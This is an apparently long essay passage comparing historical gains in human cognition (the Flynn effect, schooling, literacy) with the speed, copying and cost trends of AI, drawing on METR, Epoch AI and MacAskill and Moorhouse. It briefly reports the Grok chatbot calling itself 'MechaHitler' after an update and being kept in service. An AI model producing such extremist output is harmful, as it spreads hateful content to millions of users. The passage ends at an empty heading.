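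*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people. Scores rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or almost 30 points altogether. The pace was under 1 point a decade before the 1920s, then about 7 until 1935, 2 until 1947, 3 until the mid-1970s and a little over 2 after that. Lisa Trahan and colleagues combined 285 studies in 2014 and estimated gains of 2.3 points a decade overall and 2.9 on modern versions of the main tests.

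The rate of increase also depended on the kind of test. Scores on fluid tests, such as completing a pattern of shapes, which require reasoning but little knowledge, rose by 4.1 points a decade. Scores on crystallized tests, which cover vocabulary and general knowledge, rose by only 2.1 points a decade and had almost stopped rising by the late 1980s.

### Smarter, or better at tests

Taken literally, a gain of 30 points means the average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. People of that generation ran railways and universities, so the gain can't have been in everything we normally call "intelligence".

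People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. If *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests that depend on it most. In a simple model, a person's expected score on one part of a test is τ + λη, where η is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly that part depends on it, and τ measures how easy that part is for people of a given ability. Comparisons between generations are fair only if τ and λ stay the same, a condition called measurement invariance. If λ is 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.6 for pattern puzzles, a 10-point rise in ability would raise vocabulary scores by 8 points and puzzle scores by 6. If puzzle scores rise by 12 instead, something has made the puzzles easier for people of the same ability.

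*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) checked this condition in five sets of test results, including Dutch adults' scores from 1967 and 1999, and found it "untenable". Only some parts of the tests were biased between generations, so part of the rise could still be a real gain in ability. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on the tests they considered less dependent on *g*. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the link between different abilities weakened, perhaps because people were specialising more.

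Flynn came to think that people had acquired a habit of abstract thought. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, though the person in 1900 may have known much more about rabbits than a modern test-taker. Classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases are useful skills in science, law and computing, so on this view the gain matters beyond the tests but is narrower than a rise in intelligence.

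### Schooling, food and family size

Schools are an obvious place to learn such habits. Pupils who stay in school longer also tend to have had higher scores to begin with, which makes the effect of schooling hard to isolate. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, that dealt with this in one of three ways:

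| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| People with similar scores in childhood who then had different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure is the least useful for explaining a lasting rise. It was larger for subjects that schools teach directly, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed those children into adulthood. The first figure may be too high, because childhood tests measure ability imperfectly and adjusting for them doesn't fully remove earlier differences. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education raises scores at all.

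Changes in the law give the most convincing estimate of how much schooling raises IQ. Norway made children stay in school for two more years, but introduced the rule at different times in different municipalities. Each extra year of school raised young men's scores on a later military intelligence test by about 3.7 points. Average schooling worldwide rose by just under 0.8 years a decade after 1950. Using a lower figure of 2.1 points per year of school, that would add about 1.6 points a decade, over half of the Flynn effect. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the tenth year of school adds as much as the fifth, and most of the countries with IQ data are relatively rich.

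Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling explains the large gains on fluid tests, because they expect schooling to improve knowledge more than reasoning. The studies of changes in the law give little support for this distinction. An extra year of school raised fluid scores by 2.3 points and crystallized scores by 1.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Better food and fewer childhood infections probably helped too, because a growing brain needs a lot of energy. This would explain why even infants' scores rose, and perhaps why gains slowed during the Second World War, but it doesn't explain why adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests. The evidence that smaller families helped is weaker. If parents with fewer children could do more for each one, scores should have risen fastest where birth rates were low, but since 1960 scores have risen somewhat faster where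 birth rates were high.

Pietschnig and Voracek favour a theory that combines several of these causes, in which safer and healthier surroundings lead people to have fewer children and to have them later, and allow each child's abilities to develop further. The theory fits the erratic record partly because it allows the causes to differ between countries, which also makes it hard to disprove.

### Seventeen times as many exceptional people

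The number of people with very high scores offers another test of how much of the gain was real. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.13% of people score higher. If everyone's score rises by 15 points, 145 is two standard deviations above the new average, and about 2.3% of people exceed it. In a country of 10 million, the number of people above 145 would grow from about 13,500 to about 227,500. At 3 points a decade, a 15-point rise would take 50 years.

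| Change in the population | Share above the old 145 | Multiple of the original share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1 |
| Average rises by 3.3 points | 0.27% | 2 |
| Average rises by 15 points | 2.3% | 17 |
| Average rises by 15 points, standard deviation falls from 15 to 12 | 0.62% | 5 |
| Average rises by 30 points | 16% | 118 |

Flynn noticed this problem in 1987. Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points in thirty years, which implied a more than fiftyfold rise in the share scoring above 150. He thought this should have caused an unmistakable cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one, and the Netherlands was granting fewer patents than before.

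Some researchers point to signs of growing ability outside IQ tests, such as younger top chess players and more patents and scientific papers worldwide. But young chess players now have computers and better coaching, and governments and companies have funded many more researchers. Brilliant people may also have become more common, with their extra ability offset by harder research problems. That explanation is weaker for schoolwork, because most of the material did not become harder to learn. Yet American achievement test scores stagnated or fell during some of the years when IQ scores rose, partly because a wider range of students took the tests.

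So nothing in the record seems to match a seventeenfold increase. One explanation is that the abilities that make someone exceptional rose much less than test scores did. A rise of only 3.3 points would have doubled the number of people above 145, and a doubling would be much easier to overlook. Another explanation is that most of the gain went to people with low scores, in which case the average gain could be large and real without producing many more people at the top. The spread of scores has narrowed in several countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the Danish gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were concentrated near the bottom.

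### The reversal

Scores have since begun to fall in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in 13 countries. Some researchers attributed the declines to genes, arguing that less intelligent parents were having more children and that better schools and health had hidden the effect on scores for a while.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used the military test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to test whether IQ scores changed because some families were having more children than others. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. If family size were the cause, brothers should not show the trend, since a younger brother doesn't get systematically better or worse genes than an older one. But the rise, the turning point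 and the fall all appeared among brothers. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains that the analysis had to allow for younger brothers typically scoring lower, and for the growing number of men with missing scores, who tended to have low-scoring brothers. Men with low scores also weren't having more children than others.

This is strong evidence against the genetic explanation in Norway, but it doesn't identify what changed in the environment. American studies discussed in *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* suggest that the Flynn effect in the United States emerged mainly between families. Families differ in income, schooling and much else besides genes, so this finding isn't evidence of a genetic cause.

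The newest Norwegian evidence suggests that the fall in scores may be due as much to the test as to any change in the men who take it. The armed forces have used the same questions since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) traces most of the decline to word comprehension and numerical reasoning, and finds that a change in general ability does not explain it. A young man today may not know a word that was common in 1954, and may do sums on his phone. If so, people have lost some specific skills without becoming less intelligent. Nordmo and colleagues also attribute the rise in scores to specific abilities, so it may not show that people became more intelligent.

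Scores have not stopped rising everywhere. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* covers about 200 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. It found gains on most tests between 1992 and 2012 but a decline on verbal analogies by 2016. The group is too small and selective to represent Austria.

### Pinker on reasoning and peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the Flynn effect helped make societies more peaceful. He argued that abstract reasoning helps people step back from their own point of view and see that a rule which protects them should also protect others. Scores rose most on this kind of reasoning, and violence declined in many places in the second half of the twentieth century. He also cited evidence that people with higher scores commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate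 more in experiments. He called this possible influence a "moral Flynn effect" and treated it as one of several causes of the decline, alongside effective states and trade.

The timing of the IQ gains does not fit the decline in violence well. Scores rose fastest between the two world wars, and the second was the deadliest war in history. Murder rates in western Europe had already fallen a long way by 1900, before anyone measured IQ. In the United States, the murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980 while scores kept rising. Other causes could have outweighed a modest benefit from better reasoning, but then the general decline in violence is weak evidence for that benefit too. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue that very large wars are so rare and so destructive that several decades without one don't show that the risk has fallen.

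Even if people with higher scores than their contemporaries are less violent, a generation with higher scores than its grandparents may not be, particularly if the two differences involve different abilities. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that tested whether the IQ points people gain from education themselves improve their lives. People can also use better reasoning for bad ends, as educated readers did when they refined the theory of witchcraft.

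Pinker's mechanism is plausible, and it may have contributed to changes such as growing support for equal rights. The evidence doesn't show that it made wars or murders much rarer.

### Why so little disruption proves little

Society came closer to absorbing this gain smoothly than any other past gain. People kept as much control of their future as before, and no historian traces a war or revolution to rising scores. The benefits spread widely, and in some countries the people who had scored lowest gained most. In rural Kenya, children's scores rose by about 25 points between 1984 and 1998. The gain reached people through schools, meals and everyday habits, so no company or government could keep it for itself.

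But a society could cope well with a small or narrow gain in cognition and still cope badly with a large one. If people mainly became more used to abstract puzzles, societies had little to adjust to, and the calm that followed is almost no evidence of what a large gain would do. A forecaster who instead treats the full 30 points as a real gain in cognition has a much larger precedent, but has to explain why there don't seem to be many more exceptional people. The three points a decade that Hanson extrapolated towards superintelligence are therefore a poor guide to how societies would cope with it. Superhuman AI would, by definition, add ability above the best human level, and the Flynn effect is least visible at the top of the human range.

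## Speed: decades against months

IQ scores took about a century to rise by 30 points. Reading, schooling and research also grew so slowly that most people saw only part of the change in their lifetimes. By contrast, the best-known measures of AI double in less than a year.

"Speed" can mean how fast one system thinks, how fast capability improves, or how fast people put a capability to use. None of the past gains made anyone think faster, so a censor in 1600 could still read a pamphlet in less time than its author had taken to write it. AI systems write faster than anyone can read, so even if AI never improved again, their supervisors would have to check a sample of the work or get other software to check it.

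Improvement is easier to compare with history:

| Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Share of western Europeans who could read, late fifteenth to eighteenth century | about 200 years |
| Average years of schooling worldwide, 1950–2010 | about 47 years |
| US research effort since the 1930s | about 16 years |
| Length of software task that the best AI completes half the time | 4 to 7 months |

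IQ is missing because the scale has no true zero, so a doubled score would mean nothing.

The units differ too, and doubling the number of readers in Europe may well have been a bigger change than doubling the length of a programming task. But the table shows how long people had to adjust. An education minister in the second half of the twentieth century might have seen average schooling double once in a whole career, while a minister responsible for AI could see task length double seven or more times in a single four-year term.

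### What the task lengths measure

The figures for AI come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. People and models attempt the same software tasks, and METR rates each task by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, not the model's, and the model will still fail at some shorter tasks.

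Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had only estimated how long people would need.

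*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, after an earlier version of the chart showed task length doubling every four months. Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems by checking its answers automatically, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

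The same proportional increase in task length can also bring different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look faster than it was. It matters less for recent models, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length.

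Benchmarks consist of tidy tasks, so results from real work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
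| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If researchers were giving the agents similar work in both months, the length of task that agents could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Ramez Naam, the engineer whose example of self-improving chip design Vinding borrowed, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than benchmark scores suggest for the same models. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he puts the frontier at 26.7 hours at the start of September. His ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that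 OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Some of the gap may come from research tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But he makes a good case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do reliably. The figures suggest that agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving faster than their reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can check its work and try again, but much less useful to a hospital.

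### A century in a decade

The most detailed argument that AI will speed up technology in general comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They start with AI research effort, meaning the number of human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute to research. To estimate how fast it is growing, they multiply several trends:

1. The largest training runs use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make that power about three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computing power by more than 10.
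2. A tenfold gain of this kind also makes models cheaper to run, so companies can run roughly ten times as many copies of a model at a given level of ability.
3. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI's growth as 600 times faster, which is 2,400% divided by 4%. Comparing annual percentages exaggerates the difference, because compounding inflates the percentage when something doubles several times within the year. At these rates, AI research effort doubles in about 11 weeks and human research effort in about 18 years, so by doubling time AI's growth is about 80 times faster.

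Even very fast growth in AI's contribution to research has little effect on the total while that contribution is small. The effect becomes large once AI contributes about as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse considered likely by 2045. The decade in their "century in a decade" begins soon after that point.

To work out how much extra research it would take, they use the growth formula from the population section with one change. They raise research effort to the power of 3/4, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's results. A hundred times as many researchers then achieve only about 30 times as much. Because duplication now explains some of the fall in research productivity, they lower β to 2.4. With research effort growing by 4% a year, productivity grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

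Ten times that rate is 12.5% a year. To reach it immediately, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to keep productivity growing at that rate as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, it is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times its original level. If the growth is spread more evenly, effort has to double about once a year.

The simpler formula in the population section, g_A = g_S/β, gives a similar answer. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 69%, and dividing that by a β of 3.4 gives productivity growth of about 20% a year, compared with 1.3% today. Productivity growth would take several years to approach that rate, but the first ten years would still produce about as much progress as 95 years at 1.3%.

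Research effort grows much faster than this in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. They assume that training runs have stopped growing for lack of power and that other improvements have slowed. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. By their formula, that amounts to more than 300 years of progress.

That scenario excludes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better systems then improve it further. Such loops can easily die out. The first successful office copier, the Xerox 914, went on sale in 1959 and presumably saved time for Xerox's own engineers, but copiers did not improve explosively. For a loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI will meet this condition.

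There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, though not that the process sustains itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model therefore made them about 1.8 times as fast, but the pilot tested only one task.

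A separate METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't give the figure much weight.

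The estimate of a century of progress in a decade is weakest where research depends on experiments. More thinking doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner, and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine, simulations could replace some experiments, and AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. They also try a version of the formula in which thinking accounts for 70% of research and everything else stays fixed. Thinking then has to start about 3.7 times higher and grow 43% faster, which is well within their projections.

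One of their footnotes gives a less favourable version, credited to Phil Trammell. AI researchers first do the work they can divide among themselves, and what remains is increasingly experiments that must be done one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get any harder to find. If they do get harder, the authors concede, the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". So the estimate depends more on how much research can be done in parallel than on how fast AI grows, and nobody has measured how much can be done in parallel for research as a whole. Still, even a threefold speed-up would fit thirty years of change into ten.

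### Institutions that fall behind

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

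People learn and negotiate at much the same pace whatever the technology, and elections follow a calendar. If people and governments sped up along with technology, the same history would happen sooner, but because they don't, they would have less time to respond to each change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

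A simple illustration shows why the rate of change matters as well as its total size. Suppose capability grows by a fraction *g* each year, and institutions start out at a level that suits it. Each year they close a fraction *k* of the gap that has opened up. If *r* is their level as a share of capability, the yearly improvement in institutions is k(1 − r)/r of their current level. The share stops changing when this equals *g*, which happens at

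r = k/(k + g)

The table uses an assumed *k* of 5% a year. At that rate, institutions would need about 14 years to close half of any gap if capability stopped growing.

| Yearly growth in capability | Institutions' level, as a share of capability | How out of date they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 18 years |
| 4% | 56% | 15 years |
| 25% | 17% | 8 years |
| 100% | 5% | 4 years |

All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured *k* and institutions don't have a single "level". The last column also shows that institutions can fall further behind in capability while being fewer years out of date. When capability doubles every year, institutions suit the technology of about four years ago rather than eighteen, but capability has grown about twentyfold in those four years. To stay at 83%, they would have to close half of any gap about every seven weeks.

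AI might raise *k* by helping officials draft rules or spot problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, though they think human brains and institutional schedules will still slow decisions. They discuss lowering the peak rate of progress, either by slowing AI development or by starting the acceleration earlier, while there is less computing power to drive it. They don't claim that faster progress is worse overall.

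### How quickly AI enters use

Institutions don't have to adjust to a model that stays in a laboratory. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and diffusion, the spread of those products into actual use. They think benefits and risks come mainly from use, so they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

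Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a hospital software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was little help to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the condition. Regulators of medical devices demand evidence partly to catch such failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar rules to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

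Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades.

Even without safety concerns, organisations take time to change. Electric generators had existed for nearly 40 years before their effect became clear in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners learned, by trial and error, to redesign the buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

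In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, and it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster in any way that matters.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people who expect AI to spread slowly are looking at the wrong adopters, because the boldest users set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient today. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from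 19% to 79% in a year. Companies can be bold as well. In July 2025, after an update, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. Some researchers at OpenAI now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, Udinmwen reports, though the company says people are still central to its work. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed AI contracts worth $800 million. Hours of use may be a poor guide to importance. An official could spend a few minutes asking a chatbot for a tariff policy that affects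 world trade for years.

The reply also disputes that self-driving cars show machines must learn slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may reflect how much data today's AI needs, and future systems may need less. This is a fair point about learning, but it leaves out much of the safety argument, because developers would still have to convince regulators that a car was safe, however quickly it learned to drive.

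Both sides use evidence that suits them. The 76% includes doctors who have tried ChatGPT once as well as those who rely on it every day, and counts them the same. The figure for working hours is a 2024 average and a poor guide to the most intensive users. Naam's comparison is also evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts, since the tasks in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as those he finds for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

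But Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy while the AI Futures Project is right about a few bold adopters. Average and bold users matter for different standards of smooth absorption. Benefits spread only when ordinary clinics, schools and small firms learn to use a technology, which may well take decades. Mass violence or a loss of control could start with one army or one AI company. If both are right, the most serious dangers will arrive years before most of the benefits.

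### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Few of these limits apply to mathematics. Nobody needs a licence or a laboratory to prove a theorem, a wrong proof seldom hurts anyone, and computers can verify many correct proofs. So if AI can change any field quickly, it should be able to change mathematics quickly.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the time limit and solved five of the six, enough for gold.

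Sixteen months after that, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The steps are not strictly comparable, because Olympiad problems have known solutions and are meant to take a few hours, and because Claude had a human partner. But in 28 months, AI went from just missing gold in a school contest to helping settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics.

Correct proofs are unusually easy for a field to absorb, because mathematicians can check each one regardless of who or what found it. This one has already passed independent checks, without anyone first having to redesign a factory or retrain a workforce.

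The field coped well with some of this. It could absorb correct theorems fairly easily, because each one can be checked regardless of who or what found it. STOC also rewrote its rules for the next edition, whereas the first scientific journals appeared more than two centuries after Gutenberg. An institution with a clear problem and the power to change its own rules can evidently adjust much faster than 5% a year.

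## Copying: one trained mind, many instances

When a developer trains an AI model to use a new mathematical technique, every copy of the model can use it from the first day. None of the past gains in collective human cognition worked like this. After a mathematician masters a technique, each of her colleagues still has to learn it.

People build most skills through practice, as Kaj Sotala describes in his review of the research, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows how to respond, and he can picture how a rescue harness would strain someone's body before he attaches it. He learned this by trying things and seeing what happened. A recruit can listen to his advice, but she also needs her own practice and feedback, and any skill he hasn't passed on is lost when he dies.

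A language model's skill is stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. Training a leading model takes months, but anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Each running copy is an instance. Instances don't automatically share what they learn, so if one works out how a customer organises its accounts, the others can't use that lesson until someone adds it to their instructions or to the next round of training. Faults can spread to all of them the same way, as when an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler".

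### How many instances the chips can run

Copying the file costs almost nothing, but every instance needs chips to run on. The number of instances is therefore the computing power available divided by the power that one instance uses. Since instances may think faster or slower than people, comparing them with a human workforce takes one more step:

human equivalents = (computing power available ÷ computing power per instance) × speed relative to a person

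An instance that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the computing power, so speed cancels out of the total. That allows a shortcut, which is to count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and divide by the number a person would get through in a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, does this for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025:

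1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia, for running its models. They could perform about 10^25 operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures pointed to about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two and settled on 19 trillion.
3. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
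4. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day. That gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000. Nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to an hour of a person's thought.

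The number of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly half of them to run models for customers. If nothing else had changed, that would raise the 7 million to about 13 million.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the whole industry could run. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could make from the memory that suppliers expect to ship between 2025 and 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's best models, those agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, partly because they can work nights and weekends. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, the same chips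 could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an upper bound.

All these figures count hours, and an hour of an agent's time can be worth much less than an hour of an employee's. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI gave six recent models some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. The figures describe a workforce only for the tasks AI can already do, which are growing in number.

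The formula doesn't show that faster thinking also shortens work that can't be divided. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the thinking of 50 million people. But if a problem takes a thousand steps and each depends on the last, a single copy could finish it in a fiftieth of the time a person would need, which adding more people couldn't achieve.

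### Cheaper copies, in more hands

Each copy is also getting cheaper to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. At 47% a quarter, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds in about five months, while the price of books took the first fifty years of printing to fall that far.

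How fast costs fall depends on what one measures. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell more than 24-fold a year on one maths benchmark and about threefold on another. AI companies may also be selling some services at a loss. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and somebody to approve the result, and the cost of those probably falls much more slowly. Even so, no school system has been able to halve the cost of educating a pupil every four months or so.

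Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so developers aren't the only ones who can run cheap copies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's task lengths instead and found a lag of about 4.4 months. The true lag is probably longer, because companies often have better unreleased models.

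For comparison, the first known published instructions for casting type appeared about 90 years after Gutenberg began printing. A lag of a few months gives governments very little time to prepare for wide access to a new capability. Wide access is also hard to reverse, since a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall a file that people have downloaded. People who download the weights still need chips to run them, though. Epoch AI estimates that five developers were together using the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. Someone with one powerful computer could run a few copies of a good open-weight model, but only a large company or a government could run a million.

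### A workforce without an apprenticeship

A company can add AI instances by buying or renting chips, while a country that wants many more engineers has to wait for children to grow up and finish school. At the growth rate Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents doubles every five or six months. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a rate that would double it in about 35 years.

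A company can also move its instances to new work almost immediately, whereas the Manhattan Project took years to recruit and house its scientists. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI labs at around 10,000. If OpenAI had assigned 1% of its 7 million digital workers to AI research in 2025, they would have outnumbered that staff seven to one, although the comparison holds only for tasks GPT-5 could do.

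Each year's school graduates joined an existing workforce, but a new AI model doesn't have to work alongside older ones. When an AI company replaces a model, millions of instances can change on the same day, including those that customers had learned to trust.

Li and Bye aren't sure there will be enough work for all these agents. In some countries where schools produced more graduates than employers wanted, the frustrated graduates helped bring down governments. Surplus instances would be much less of a problem, because a company could stop running them. But people who had lost their jobs to AI instances would be in the same position as the graduates.

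### The same wrong answer

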